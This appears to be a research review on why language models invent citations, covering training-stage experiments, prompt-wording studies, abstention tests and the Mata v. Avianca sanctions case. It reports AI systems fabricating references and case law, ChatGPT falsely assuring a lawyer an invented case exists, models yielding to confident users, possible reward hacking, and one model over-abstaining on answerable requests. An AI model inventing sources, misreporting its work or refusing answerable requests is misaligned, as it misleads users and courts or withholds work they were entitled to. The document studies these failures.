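| Nonexistent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

The citation prompt increased fabrication most for well-known sources, where inventing references should have been least necessary. The prompt required at least two citations, which may explain this. Naboulsi built each of these questions around one real source, so a model that recalled it still had to find another, and a single invented reference made the whole answer count as fabricated. For nonexistent sources, the length prompt produced more fabrication than the citation prompt. But these figures are pooled, and the base models lower the rates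 for the citation prompt because they mostly stopped citing when asked to cite.

Part of the effect comes from post-trained models giving more citations. Naboulsi measured the effect with an odds ratio, which compares how strongly the request raised the odds of fabrication in post-trained and base models; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In a later analysis with fifteen checkpoints, the ratio was 6.75, and it fell to 2.28 after adjusting for the number of citations. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the part of the effect due to extra citations from the rest, because the request itself caused those citations and each one was another chance to be wrong.

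### The base model that behaved like a chatbot

Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but at first collected only 12, and later added three more from the original list: Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The result for post-trained models hardly changed, with fabrication rising from 35.2% under the plain prompt to 74.9% under the citation prompt. The new Qwen base model reduced the difference between post-trained and base models to 41.5 points (28.9 under the original plan). In the three original base models, asking for citations had lowered the raw fabrication rate, for example from 23.0% to 0.2% in Llama 3.1 70B. In the Qwen base model, it raised the rate from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as it did in post-trained models.

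Naboulsi doesn't know why, but other work on Qwen suggests a reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models mathematics questions without the formatting that usually marks a conversation. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question, whereas base models from other families often continued the text instead. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise describes Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions. Liu and colleagues tested versions with at most 7 billion parameters, so the explanation is only probable for the 72-billion-parameter version.

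If it is right, a model could learn to invent sources on request from training on questions and answers, even if no judge or program ever scored its responses.

### What permission to abstain did

The abstention prompt lowered fabrication for all three kinds of source. The biggest drop was for nonexistent sources, from 55.0% to 13.9%. Naboulsi writes that the drop was biggest for obscure sources, but in the study's own figures fabrication fell by 21 percentage points for those and 41 for nonexistent ones.

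The rate fell by less than a third for well-known sources and by about three-quarters for nonexistent ones. The models held back most when they had no real source to give, which is some evidence that they could tell these cases apart once the prompt made abstaining acceptable. However, the effect varied a lot between checkpoints, and other experiments have tried many more wordings.

Most of the improvement came from citing less. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. A model that leaves out its sources can still state an invented finding instead of saying it doesn't know. The fabrication rate also doesn't show how many correct citations the prompt removed along with the false ones.

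### Where in training the increase appears

The next table shows the raw share of answers with a fabricated citation at each stage, across all four prompts.

| Family | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

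Between 60% and 68% of the total increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. This counts against the reward-hacking explanation, because at that stage a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. However, Lambert and colleagues used synthetic data as well as public collections, so the model could have learned the habit from answers generated by another model that had been through preference tuning. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

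Preference tuning added another 12 to 16 points. This is the part of the increase that a reward for answers that look well sourced could most directly explain. An increase of that size in all three families deserves more weight than Naboulsi gives it.

During the last stage, which doesn't reward citations in the Tülu 3 recipe, the rate of fabricated citations rose by less than 2 points in the 8B family and didn't rise in the 70B family. It should have risen more if learning to guess at mathematics problems made models guess about everything else. But Huang and colleagues found that confident errors on factual questions kept increasing through this stage in the 8B family. The habit of guessing may spread to short factual answers but not to references, or the fabrication rate may already have been too high to rise much further.

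The adjusted rate for obscure sources rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final ones (4.5% to 49.8% under the original plan). The rate for well-known sources rose about as steeply, although Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be steepest for obscure sources. With twelve checkpoints, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. After seeing the first null result, Naboulsi added three checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate turned slightly negative. Naboulsi fixed the rule for choosing the added checkpoints before generating their answers.

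The failed prediction is evidence against one specific version of the reward-hacking explanation, but weaker evidence against the general idea. An evaluator who never looks up sources gives an invented one the same credit whether the question is about a famous paper or an obscure one, so this reward could easily produce a general increase in invented sources.

The comparison between obscure and nonexistent sources, which was meant to separate missing knowledge from incentives, is also hard to interpret. Naboulsi reasoned that a model whose only problem is that it can't retrieve a source should behave similarly on both. Under the plain prompt, 29.4% of answers about obscure sources contained fabrication, compared with 55.0% of answers about nonexistent ones. But Naboulsi had chosen the obscure sources from around the point where models' knowledge starts to fail, so the models probably knew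 some of them.

### Base models seldom cite anything

The base models cited sources much less often than the final releases, which lowers their fabrication rates because an answer without citations can't contain a fabricated one. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained any citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release. The two Llama base models cited something in about a fifth of their answers, and their final versions did so in more than 80%. A base model often continues the text of the prompt instead of answering it, so its low fabrication rate doesn't mean that it is careful.

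Dividing each fabrication rate by the share of answers with citations gives a fairer comparison. Among answers that cited something, about 62% from the OLMo 2 base model contained a fabrication, compared with about 63% from the final release. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was about 48% both before and after post-training. For the 8B family, it rose from about 44% to 65%. This is rough because base and post-trained models may have cited sources for different questions, and post-trained models gave more citations per answer. Still, it suggests that post-training mainly taught these models to cite, and that in two of the three families, answers with citations were about as unreliable before post-training as after.

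This problem is specific to the design, and Huang and colleagues avoided much of it in their tests of factual questions. They showed base models a few worked examples so that they would answer, and gave post-trained models the same prompts. Post-trained Mistral-7B still made 864 confident errors, compared with 63 for its base model. For Llama-3-8B the numbers were 108 and 18. Post-training can therefore lead a model to make more confident errors even when the base model does answer, although these tests covered short factual answers, not references.

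### Would a judge reward the extra citations?

Naboulsi also tested whether a simple evaluator would favor the models that fabricate more. The evaluator was a small statistical model whose inputs were the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. It had no information about whether a source existed. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Tülu 3 families and then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2.

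It preferred the final version's answer in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because that answer contained more citations. When the two answers had the same number, the preference fell to 51.6%, close to chance. Nearly all of those pairs were ties, so they are weak evidence about whether a convincing format or plausible names also affect the preference. The test does show that a judge that counts citations without checking them would favor the models that fabricate more.

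No developer trained a chatbot with this evaluator, so the result matters only if real judges behave similarly. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' votes between answers from chatbots with web search. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as ones that supported its claims.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found the opposite among researchers who could open the cited papers. In 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers did prefer answers with a greater variety of sources. Of four language models that judged the same pairs, the one trained as a reward model penalized extra citations most strongly,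 by 12.8 points, and two had no clear preference. Both answers in each pair drew on the same retrieved documents, so the comparisons provide little evidence about invented references.

Results on fake or superfluous references are also mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references swayed both human and AI judges. But *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes a test in which padding answers with genuine references did not sway GPT-4o-mini.

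Naboulsi's premise that preference tuning rewards answers with more citations is therefore plausible when judges don't check the citations, but we can't assume it holds for any particular model. Nobody has shown that the judgments used to train the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models favored such answers.

### A signal inside one model

If a model's internal activity differs between real and invented citations, the model has some information it could use to abstain. Naboulsi used a probe to look for such a difference in the 8B Tülu 3 model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen invented citation as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

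Naboulsi first trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones. It scored 0.947 on new statements of the same kind but only 0.434 on citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. The difference the probe found between true and false general statements in this model did not carry over to citations.

A probe trained on citations did much better, scoring 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. Naboulsi measured a question's difficulty by how readily the base model cited anything for it, and a similar probe trained to predict that measure scored only 0.522.

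So this model's internal activity contains information about which citations are fabricated. This doesn't show that the model recognizes them as fabricated, because the probe reads activity across the words of the citation and could be picking up unusual names or titles. The result also comes from only one small model, run at reduced numerical precision to fit on Naboulsi's own computer. Other researchers have studied such signals in more detail.

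### How reliable the counts are

Naboulsi worked alone and hand-labeled every citation used to check the judge, without seeing the judge's verdicts. No second person labeled the citations, so the experiment has no measure of how often two people would agree.

The judge made a fair number of mistakes. In a sample of 150 citations chosen to include many fabrications, the judge and the databases together caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations they labeled fabricated were actually fabricated. Legal citations were a particular problem because the judge couldn't search the case-law database, so it may have accepted real case names with the wrong volume and page numbers.

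The judge also changed during the study. After the first 16,500 citations, the share it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. Comparing time periods also showed no clear difference between prompts, but a test based on how much the judge had searched showed one, almost entirely under the abstention prompt, so the results for that prompt need the most caution.

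These problems make the exact percentages uncertain. They are much less likely to explain the main result, which is large, appears in all three fields and holds with and without the correction.

This result may not apply to the strongest current models, because the main experiment included only open models with at most 72 billion parameters. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the length prompt raised the odds of fabrication about sixfold and the citation prompt less than threefold, whereas the citation prompt had the larger effect in the open models.

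### Reward, obedience or missing knowledge

Missing knowledge is part of any explanation, since a model that could recall a suitable source would be less likely to invent one. But it can't explain the effect of the prompt. When a question asked about a source that doesn't exist, no model could recall a real citation, yet the share of fabricated answers ranged from 14% to 68% depending on the wording.

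Instruction-following explains more of the results. Post-trained models gave citations when asked for them and held back when the prompt allowed it. This behavior appeared mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to respond to requests, but also in a base model that probably already treated prompts as requests. Naboulsi acknowledges that the length prompt rules out a simple preference for longer answers, but not the possibility that the models were simply following instructions.

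Obedience doesn't explain why a model that can't meet a request invents something instead of declining. A user who requests two citations isn't asking for false ones. The model must have learned that an answer in the requested form is better than admitting it has no source, and it could have learned this from example answers or from judges who marked down the admission. Instruction-following and reward hacking can therefore be parts of the same explanation, in which rewarding apparent compliance teaches the model to match the form of a request without fulfilling it.

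Naboulsi's conclusion about reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards and comparing their citations. The outcome is hard to predict. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk rewarded a model for citation count, legal jargon and length, and it mostly stopped giving definite answers to yes-or-no legal questions.

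## How the wording of a request changes the rate of invented references

Users can't change the rewards used to train a model, but they can choose how to word a request. The rate of fabrication varied widely across Naboulsi's four prompts, even for sources that don't exist.

The wording of a request can raise the rate of invented references in two ways. It can ask for something the model knows less about, such as papers from the past two years instead of classics. It can also make abstaining look like disobedience, for example by demanding exactly five references. Only the second bears on whether training rewards an answer over "I don't know". A model that can't recall five recent papers lacks knowledge, but if it lists five anyway, it has also learned to give a full list rather than a shorter, accurate one.

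Here is one request in four wordings. Suppose that the Oslo trial in the third never took place.

| Wording | Easiest acceptable reply |
|---|---|
| "Is there any research on whether standing desks reduce back pain?" | A general summary, with or without named studies |
| "List five studies from 2024 and 2025 showing that standing desks reduce back pain, with authors, journal and DOI." | Five complete references |
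| "In one sentence, what did the 2024 Oslo trial of standing desks find?" | One sentence reporting a result |
| "Which studies show that standing desks reduce back pain? If you can't recall any that you're sure exist, say so." | A study the model remembers, or an admission that it remembers none |

An honest reply is possible in every case. A model asked for five studies could list two and add that it can't name any others. But that reply breaks an explicit instruction, whereas answering "I don't know" in the last case follows one.

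### Five ways of asking for references

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, put the same 144 questions to four models in five ways. There were 24 questions from each of six areas, including medicine, the humanities and software engineering, in forms such as "What evidence supports...". The models were Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two much smaller open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and none could search. Each had to write a short text followed by a reference list with fixed fields for title, authors, venue, year and DOI.

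- The baseline prompt requested one academic paragraph with exactly five references.
- The temporal prompt added a strict range of publication years. Every range ended in 2025, and the median range was five years long.
- The survey prompt requested a summary of related work, sorted into three or four approaches, with eight references.
- The non-disclosure prompt was the baseline plus an instruction not to claim access to memorized training documents, a policy that some commercial writing assistants might have.
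- The combined prompt included all three constraints and requested eight references.

As Zhao and colleagues describe them, none of these prompts offered the model a way to decline.

The four models produced 17,443 references. Software looked each one up in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and gave the closest match a score between 0 and 1. The title counted for 60% of the score, the authors for 20%, the year for 15% and the venue for 5%. A reference that scored at least 0.85 counted as existing. One that scored below 0.60 or had no match counted as fabricated, and the rest were unresolved.

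Each cell below gives the share of existing references, then the share of fabricated ones. The rest were unresolved.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% / 15.7% | 23.5% / 28.1% | 6.8% / 36.9% | 9.0% / 44.2% |
| Temporal | 11.9% / 34.7% | 1.9% / 45.1% | 1.1% / 39.4% | 1.4% / 45.5% |
| Survey | 47.5% / 16.1% | 20.3% / 30.2% | 3.8% / 43.6% | 2.0% / 54.7% |
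| Non-disclosure | 34.9% / 16.5% | 17.5% / 31.7% | 4.5% / 39.8% | 7.8% / 41.0% |
| Combined | 10.6% / 35.9% | 0.5% / 45.2% | 0.8% / 38.6% | 0.1% / 50.7% |

Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt, so the results depend heavily on what those references were. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand. Of the 35 unresolved ones, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unclear. If these proportions held across all models and prompts, Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate would be about 37% with the baseline prompt and 59% with the temporal one. A sample of 35 is too small to show whether they do, but the adjustment doesn't change the direction of any prompt's effect.

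Asking for papers from a given range of years produced by far the worst results. At most 2.6% of the references were dated outside the range, but hardly any of the papers could be confirmed, a pattern Zhao and colleagues call "compliance without substance". With this prompt, all four models also kept to the requested number, averaging between 4.99 and 5.01 references per answer, so they seldom, if ever, gave a shorter list because they had run out of papers.

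The survey prompt raised Claude Sonnet's share of existing references by about 9 percentage points, probably because an overview can cite well-known papers and Claude Sonnet could reproduce enough of them. Qwen's share fell from 9% to 2%, and its fabrication rate was the highest in the study. GPT-4o's change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The non-disclosure instruction had little effect. Claude Sonnet and Qwen showed no clear change, and the drops for GPT-4o and LLaMA were barely distinguishable from chance. Models also left out more DOIs under this instruction, which made real papers harder to confirm and may explain part of those drops.

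Zhao and colleagues used only one template for each prompt. Asking for a survey in different words, for example, might have given a different result.

### Recent papers and famous ones

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, also found that all ten commercial models tested did worse when asked for recent work. The requests covered about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. When models were asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, database searches failed to confirm 55.0% of the references they gave. When they were asked for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)", the figure was 74.1%.

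These percentages overstate how many papers the models invented. Across the whole study, 58% of the unconfirmed references scored just below the cutoff for a match. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and 71 were real. So most of the "hallucinated" references were probably real papers with some details wrong. The cutoff also affects how much the models differ. Under the strict cutoff, the share of unconfirmed references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. (These totals are lower than the two figures above, presumably because they include prompts that had the model choose from a supplied list of papers.) Counting near matches as real narrows the range to 9% to 24%.

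Changed dates may explain part of the effect in both studies. If a model changes a real paper's date from 2015 to 2022 to fit the request, the reference loses the points for a correct year and may no longer count as confirmed. But this can't explain all of Zhao and colleagues' results. Their scoring gives a real title with the right authors at least 0.80, well above the cutoff for fabrication, and Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate still more than doubled.

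Naser's explanation is that training data contain many mentions of famous papers and few or none of new ones. The differences between fields support this. The requests had the same sentence structure in every field, but the share of unconfirmed references was 26.6% for language AI, where much of the research is free online, and 50.1% for structural engineering, where much of it is behind paywalls.

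Repeating a request also helps separate real references from invented ones. Naser sent each request three times. Of the references a model gave in only one of the three answers, 28.6% were confirmed in databases, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that valid references recurred much more often than invented ones.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science. They found that 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. These are the dates the models wrote on the references, not years the researchers asked for, so what looks like an even stronger effect of recency may partly reflect a tendency to put recent dates on invented papers.

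### A control that forbade citations

Naser also tested whether models invent references when nobody requests any. In 3,030 control answers on the same topics, the ten models gave no formal citations. Naser concludes that models fabricate references because they are asked for them, not because of an intrinsic tendency.

The control can't support that conclusion, because its instructions included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references". The result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite. The prompt in a proper control would not mention citations. Naboulsi's plain prompt comes closer, and post-trained models still invented citations when given it. But the questions were about sources, so nobody has measured how often models invent references when answering ordinary questions.

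The instructions for Naser's other prompts included "Only cite papers you are confident exist", followed by "List at least 8 papers". A model that is confident of only three papers can't follow both. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave roughly half as many references as the other models, or fewer, and had the two lowest rates of unconfirmed references under the strict cutoff. Naser suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when confident. They may also recall the literature more accurately, but the other models' longer lists would be easy to explain if the quota affected their output more than the warning did.

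### Quotas and required fields

Asking for more references doesn't reliably make models invent a larger share of them. Xu and colleagues requested 10, 20 or 30 at a time and found no consistent difference. They take this as a sign that the problem lies in what models know about the literature.

That is reasonable, but ten is already a large number to ask for. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a request changes from "any papers you know" to a fixed number, which is where the pressure to fill a list would begin. Zhao and colleagues raised the number from five to eight, but they changed the task at the same time.

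A strict format could also push a model to invent references, because a required field leaves no obvious place for "I don't know". Xu and colleagues required references in JSON, a machine-readable format with labeled fields, and the other two studies also required complete details. None of the three compared strict and looser formats, so they can't show how much the format matters.

Requests to operate software provide better evidence. For *Phare*, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Giskard, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of tools and the details each tool required. Leaving one of those details out of the user's request reduced accuracy more than any other change they tried, because models tended to make up the missing value instead of holding back. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, gives the example of a tool that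 requires a first name, a surname and an age when the user has supplied only the names. No amount of training data could tell a model the age of an unspecified person, so it should ask, and an invented age can't be blamed on the subject being obscure.

### Short answers and confident users

Phare also tested whether telling a model to be brief makes it less accurate. Le Jeune and colleagues turned stories from satirical websites and similar sources into serious-looking questions and put them to 17 models. They gave the models either neutral instructions or instructions to answer concisely or "in a few words". Eleven models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%.

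One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won an election. A model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called the "Colère" plan, which does not exist.

Dora's explanation is that rejecting a false story takes more words than going along with it. This is plausible for a full rebuttal, but "I know of no such plan" is shorter than the answer about Italy. An instruction to be brief may instead suggest that the user wants an answer without objections to the question. Phare didn't test either explanation.

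Naboulsi found that requesting longer answers increased fabrication. This doesn't necessarily contradict Phare's result, because the two studies counted different errors. A longer answer has more room for invented citations, while Phare measured whether models went along with a false story. Three language models judged Phare's answers by vote. When a question was reasonable and only the original answer was satirical, they accepted any answer that didn't repeat the satire, even if it contained other inventions.

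A confident user can have a similar effect. Le Jeune and colleagues presented 17 models with conspiracy theories, medical myths and other doubtful claims, in tones ranging from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Ten models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%. Dora suspects that training on human preferences makes models too agreeable. This is only indirect evidence about citations, because agreeing with a myth isn't the same as inventing a reference.

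Tone and brevity affected different models, so one general weakness, such as a tendency to please users, is unlikely to explain both results. The three Claude models in the test did worse when told to be brief, but tone had no clear effect on them. Tone did affect GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max and two other models, but being told to be brief had no clear effect on those four.

### Questions that assume something false

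The question about elite units is hard partly because it assumes the plan exists. A user who asks which country is involved seems to want the name of a country, whereas asking whether the plan exists would invite a yes or no.

Reasoning before answering has not solved this problem. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim the user stated outright, but they had no statistical advantage on leading questions with subtle false assumptions. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result may no longer hold.

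A request for a missing reference can contain a false assumption, as when a lawyer asks about a ruling that no court made. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models to supply it in full. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated, so there was no real reference to restore, although another paper might have supported the same claim.

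Across 24,518 responses, the models fabricated a reference 55.4% of the time and declined 1.7% of the time. The fabrication rate was 35.3% among the five models first released in 2026. Topaz and colleagues don't report separate rates for the passages that had contained fabrications, so we can't tell from the study how much the false assumption contributed.

When ordered to supply a reference, Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, and each of the other 24 models in less than 3%. Such an order therefore doesn't force a model to produce a reference, and how a model responds depends on what its developers have taught it.

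Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, but it isn't clear that it declined the right requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated in 13.0% of its responses. If the two models know the literature about equally well, Opus 4.8 must have declined many requests it could have met, which is called over-abstention. The comparison is rough because the models didn't all receive the same mix of passages.

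### Permission to say "I don't know"

Warning a model to be accurate works less well than allowing it to abstain. Naser told the model to cite only papers it was confident about but didn't say what to do if it wasn't confident, and many references still went unconfirmed. The original birthday prompt asked for an answer "if you know" and also didn't say what to do otherwise.

Explicit permission can work very well, as it did in Naboulsi's experiment, and a prompt can go further by stating a numerical penalty for errors. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain, using both questions the models could answer and questions they should have declined. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered a question they should have declined, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 6% of the time. But a model that always abstained would also score perfectly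 on that measure, and the two GPT-4o models wrongly abstained on 10% of the answerable questions.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found a much larger loss of accuracy on logic problems. They gave three models some statements and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The same change made little difference on ordinary four-option questions.

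Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right. Guessing between true and false would give 50%, so a model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 66%. The models did know some of the answers, but they may well have been unsure on most of these questions, so the researchers' conclusion that they could have answered all along is too strong.

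When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", models chose it nearly as often. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers also found that the habit of choosing the extra option emerges during instruction tuning. So an extra option can prompt a model to abstain, much as a demand for five references can prompt it to invent some, and neither response reliably shows what the model knows.

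### Harder requests and pressure to answer

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, propose measuring how much wording matters by the average absolute difference between a model's hallucination rate on each prompt and its mean rate over all prompts. For the fabrication rates that Zhao and colleagues report, this difference is about 9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and less than 2 for LLaMA.

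The measure mixes the effect of harder requests with the effect of pressure to answer, though Anh-Hoang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the prompt is the cause. Most of Claude Sonnet's variation comes from the two prompts that restricted the years, which asked for different papers that Claude Sonnet was less likely to have learned. LLaMA's low value isn't evidence that it handles bad prompts well, because it could barely supply real references under the baseline prompt and so had little accuracy to lose.

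Researchers can isolate the effect of difficulty by keeping the wording the same and changing the subject, as Naser did across four fields. They can isolate the effect of pressure to answer by keeping the question the same and changing only whether abstaining is acceptable. Naboulsi's questions about nonexistent sources are the best example of this. Both comparisons show large differences, so difficulty and pressure to answer each affect the rate of invented references.

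The temporal prompt probably combined them. The range of years made real papers harder to recall, and the demand for exactly five discouraged a shorter list. Zhao and colleagues could test this by repeating the prompt with permission to list fewer papers. If the models can distinguish papers they can recall from papers they can't, the lists should get shorter and most of the added fabrications should disappear. Otherwise, permission would help much less, or would remove real references along with the invented ones.

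## Invented citations in court filings and research papers

In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT for court decisions that supported his client's argument, and it invented them. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the best-known example of fabricated citations. Schwartz gave the court a record of his prompts, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, quoted several in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

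The client, Roberto Mata, said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline argued that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline. ChatGPT described the treaty and bankruptcy law in general terms, said the answer depended on the country where the case was filed, and then asserted that bankruptcy did pause the deadline, without citing any cases. Schwartz then told it to "provide case law in support", to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and to "show me more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

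The post-trained models in Naboulsi's experiment also fabricated more when the prompt demanded citations. We can't tell from a single conversation whether that demand caused the fabrication here, but Schwartz's prompts left little room for an honest reply. He asked as if supporting cases existed, while Avianca's lawyers maintained that Mata had cited no real authority for his position. If none existed, ChatGPT should have said that it knew of no such case.

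Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the decisions it cited. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find seven of the decisions. Castel ordered copies, and Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and stressed that the two lawyers had stood by the decisions after others questioned them.

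Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese*, was real, though he gave the court conflicting accounts of when and why he asked. ChatGPT answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. His question didn't demand a citation, so the answer can't be explained as compliance with such a demand. The model may have had no sign that the case was invented, or it may have learned to defend what it had already written.

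Current models can often recognize a false reference when asked about it directly. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, gave twelve models real and false references to machine-learning papers and asked them to judge each one without looking it up. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the false references and wrongly rejected 15% of the real ones. GPT-5.1 caught 84% but rejected 41% of the real ones. Most of the real references came from leading conferences, which models probably know well, and no model had to judge a reference it had just written.

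Models did much worse in a test by Xu and colleagues, which used 100 references from their audit of published papers. Half of the references were invalid. Even with web search switched on, thirteen models, most of them from 2025, judged only 38% of the references correctly on average, which is worse than chance.

### Which parts of a citation follow a pattern

ChatGPT gave Schwartz the citation *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It names the two parties, followed by the volume (925) and page (1339) in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. The Eleventh Circuit and the year are in brackets.

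Some parts of a case citation can be predicted from others. The defendant in a case about air travel is likely to be an airline. Publishers number the volumes in order, so the volume number nearly determines the year. But only a record of the decision can show which parties appear on page 1339.

Castel looked up what was printed at the places ChatGPT had cited. The table shows the eight false citations for which his ruling gives the court and year of the real decision. The last five appeared in the invented *Varghese* opinion.

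| Invented citation | Real decision printed there |
|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | D.C. Circuit, 2019 |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | Third Circuit, 1999 |
| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | Federal trial court in Washington, D.C., 2012 |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Eleventh Circuit, 1984 |
| *General Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | Fourth Circuit, 1977 |
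| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | Eleventh Circuit, 2014 |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | Eleventh Circuit, 2008 |
| *BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | Bankruptcy court in New York, 2005 |

All eight citations give the right year for the volume, four give the right court, and none gives the right case name. A model that had learned how citations work but not what these volumes contain would probably produce roughly this pattern. Every citation to volume 925 in the training text would have about the same year, so the model had many chances to learn the pairing. A volume contains decisions from several courts, so its number is a weaker guide to the court.

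Still, blind guessing would be unlikely to get as many as four courts right. The three invented Eleventh Circuit cases whose citations point to real Eleventh Circuit decisions all have page numbers above 1,100, so the model may have learned roughly where in a volume that court's decisions tend to appear. Eight citations are too few to be sure.

Two of the names belong to real cases. *Zicherman* is a Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, and *BDC 56* is an appeals court decision at 330 F.3d 111. ChatGPT gave the right volume number for both but the wrong series of books. These errors look like imperfect memories, which fits the suggestion by Kalai and colleagues that models store references unreliably. *Varghese* looks more like a case made up to meet the request.

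The *Varghese* opinion also cited six real cases by their correct names and locations, but those cases either lacked the words it quoted or didn't support its argument. One, *In re Rimstat*, concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct and doesn't discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue.

Reading the invented opinion would have exposed it quickly. It starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who had been denied boarding by an airline. *Petersen*, another invented opinion, cites itself as a precedent.

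### Errors that survive a search

Schwartz said he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". Chatbots of that period also often got the details of real cases wrong. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked several of them about randomly chosen federal cases and found that they hallucinated at least 58% of the time. The models did better on simple questions, such as which court had decided a case, than on questions about its legal content. When asked for a court's central holding, they hallucinated at least 75% of the time. Most did no better than chance at telling whether one case agreed with another.

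They also tended to accept false premises. When asked about the dissent of a judge who had not dissented, a model would often invent a dissent. Like requests for Naboulsi's nonexistent sources, these questions test whether a model will reject a false premise.

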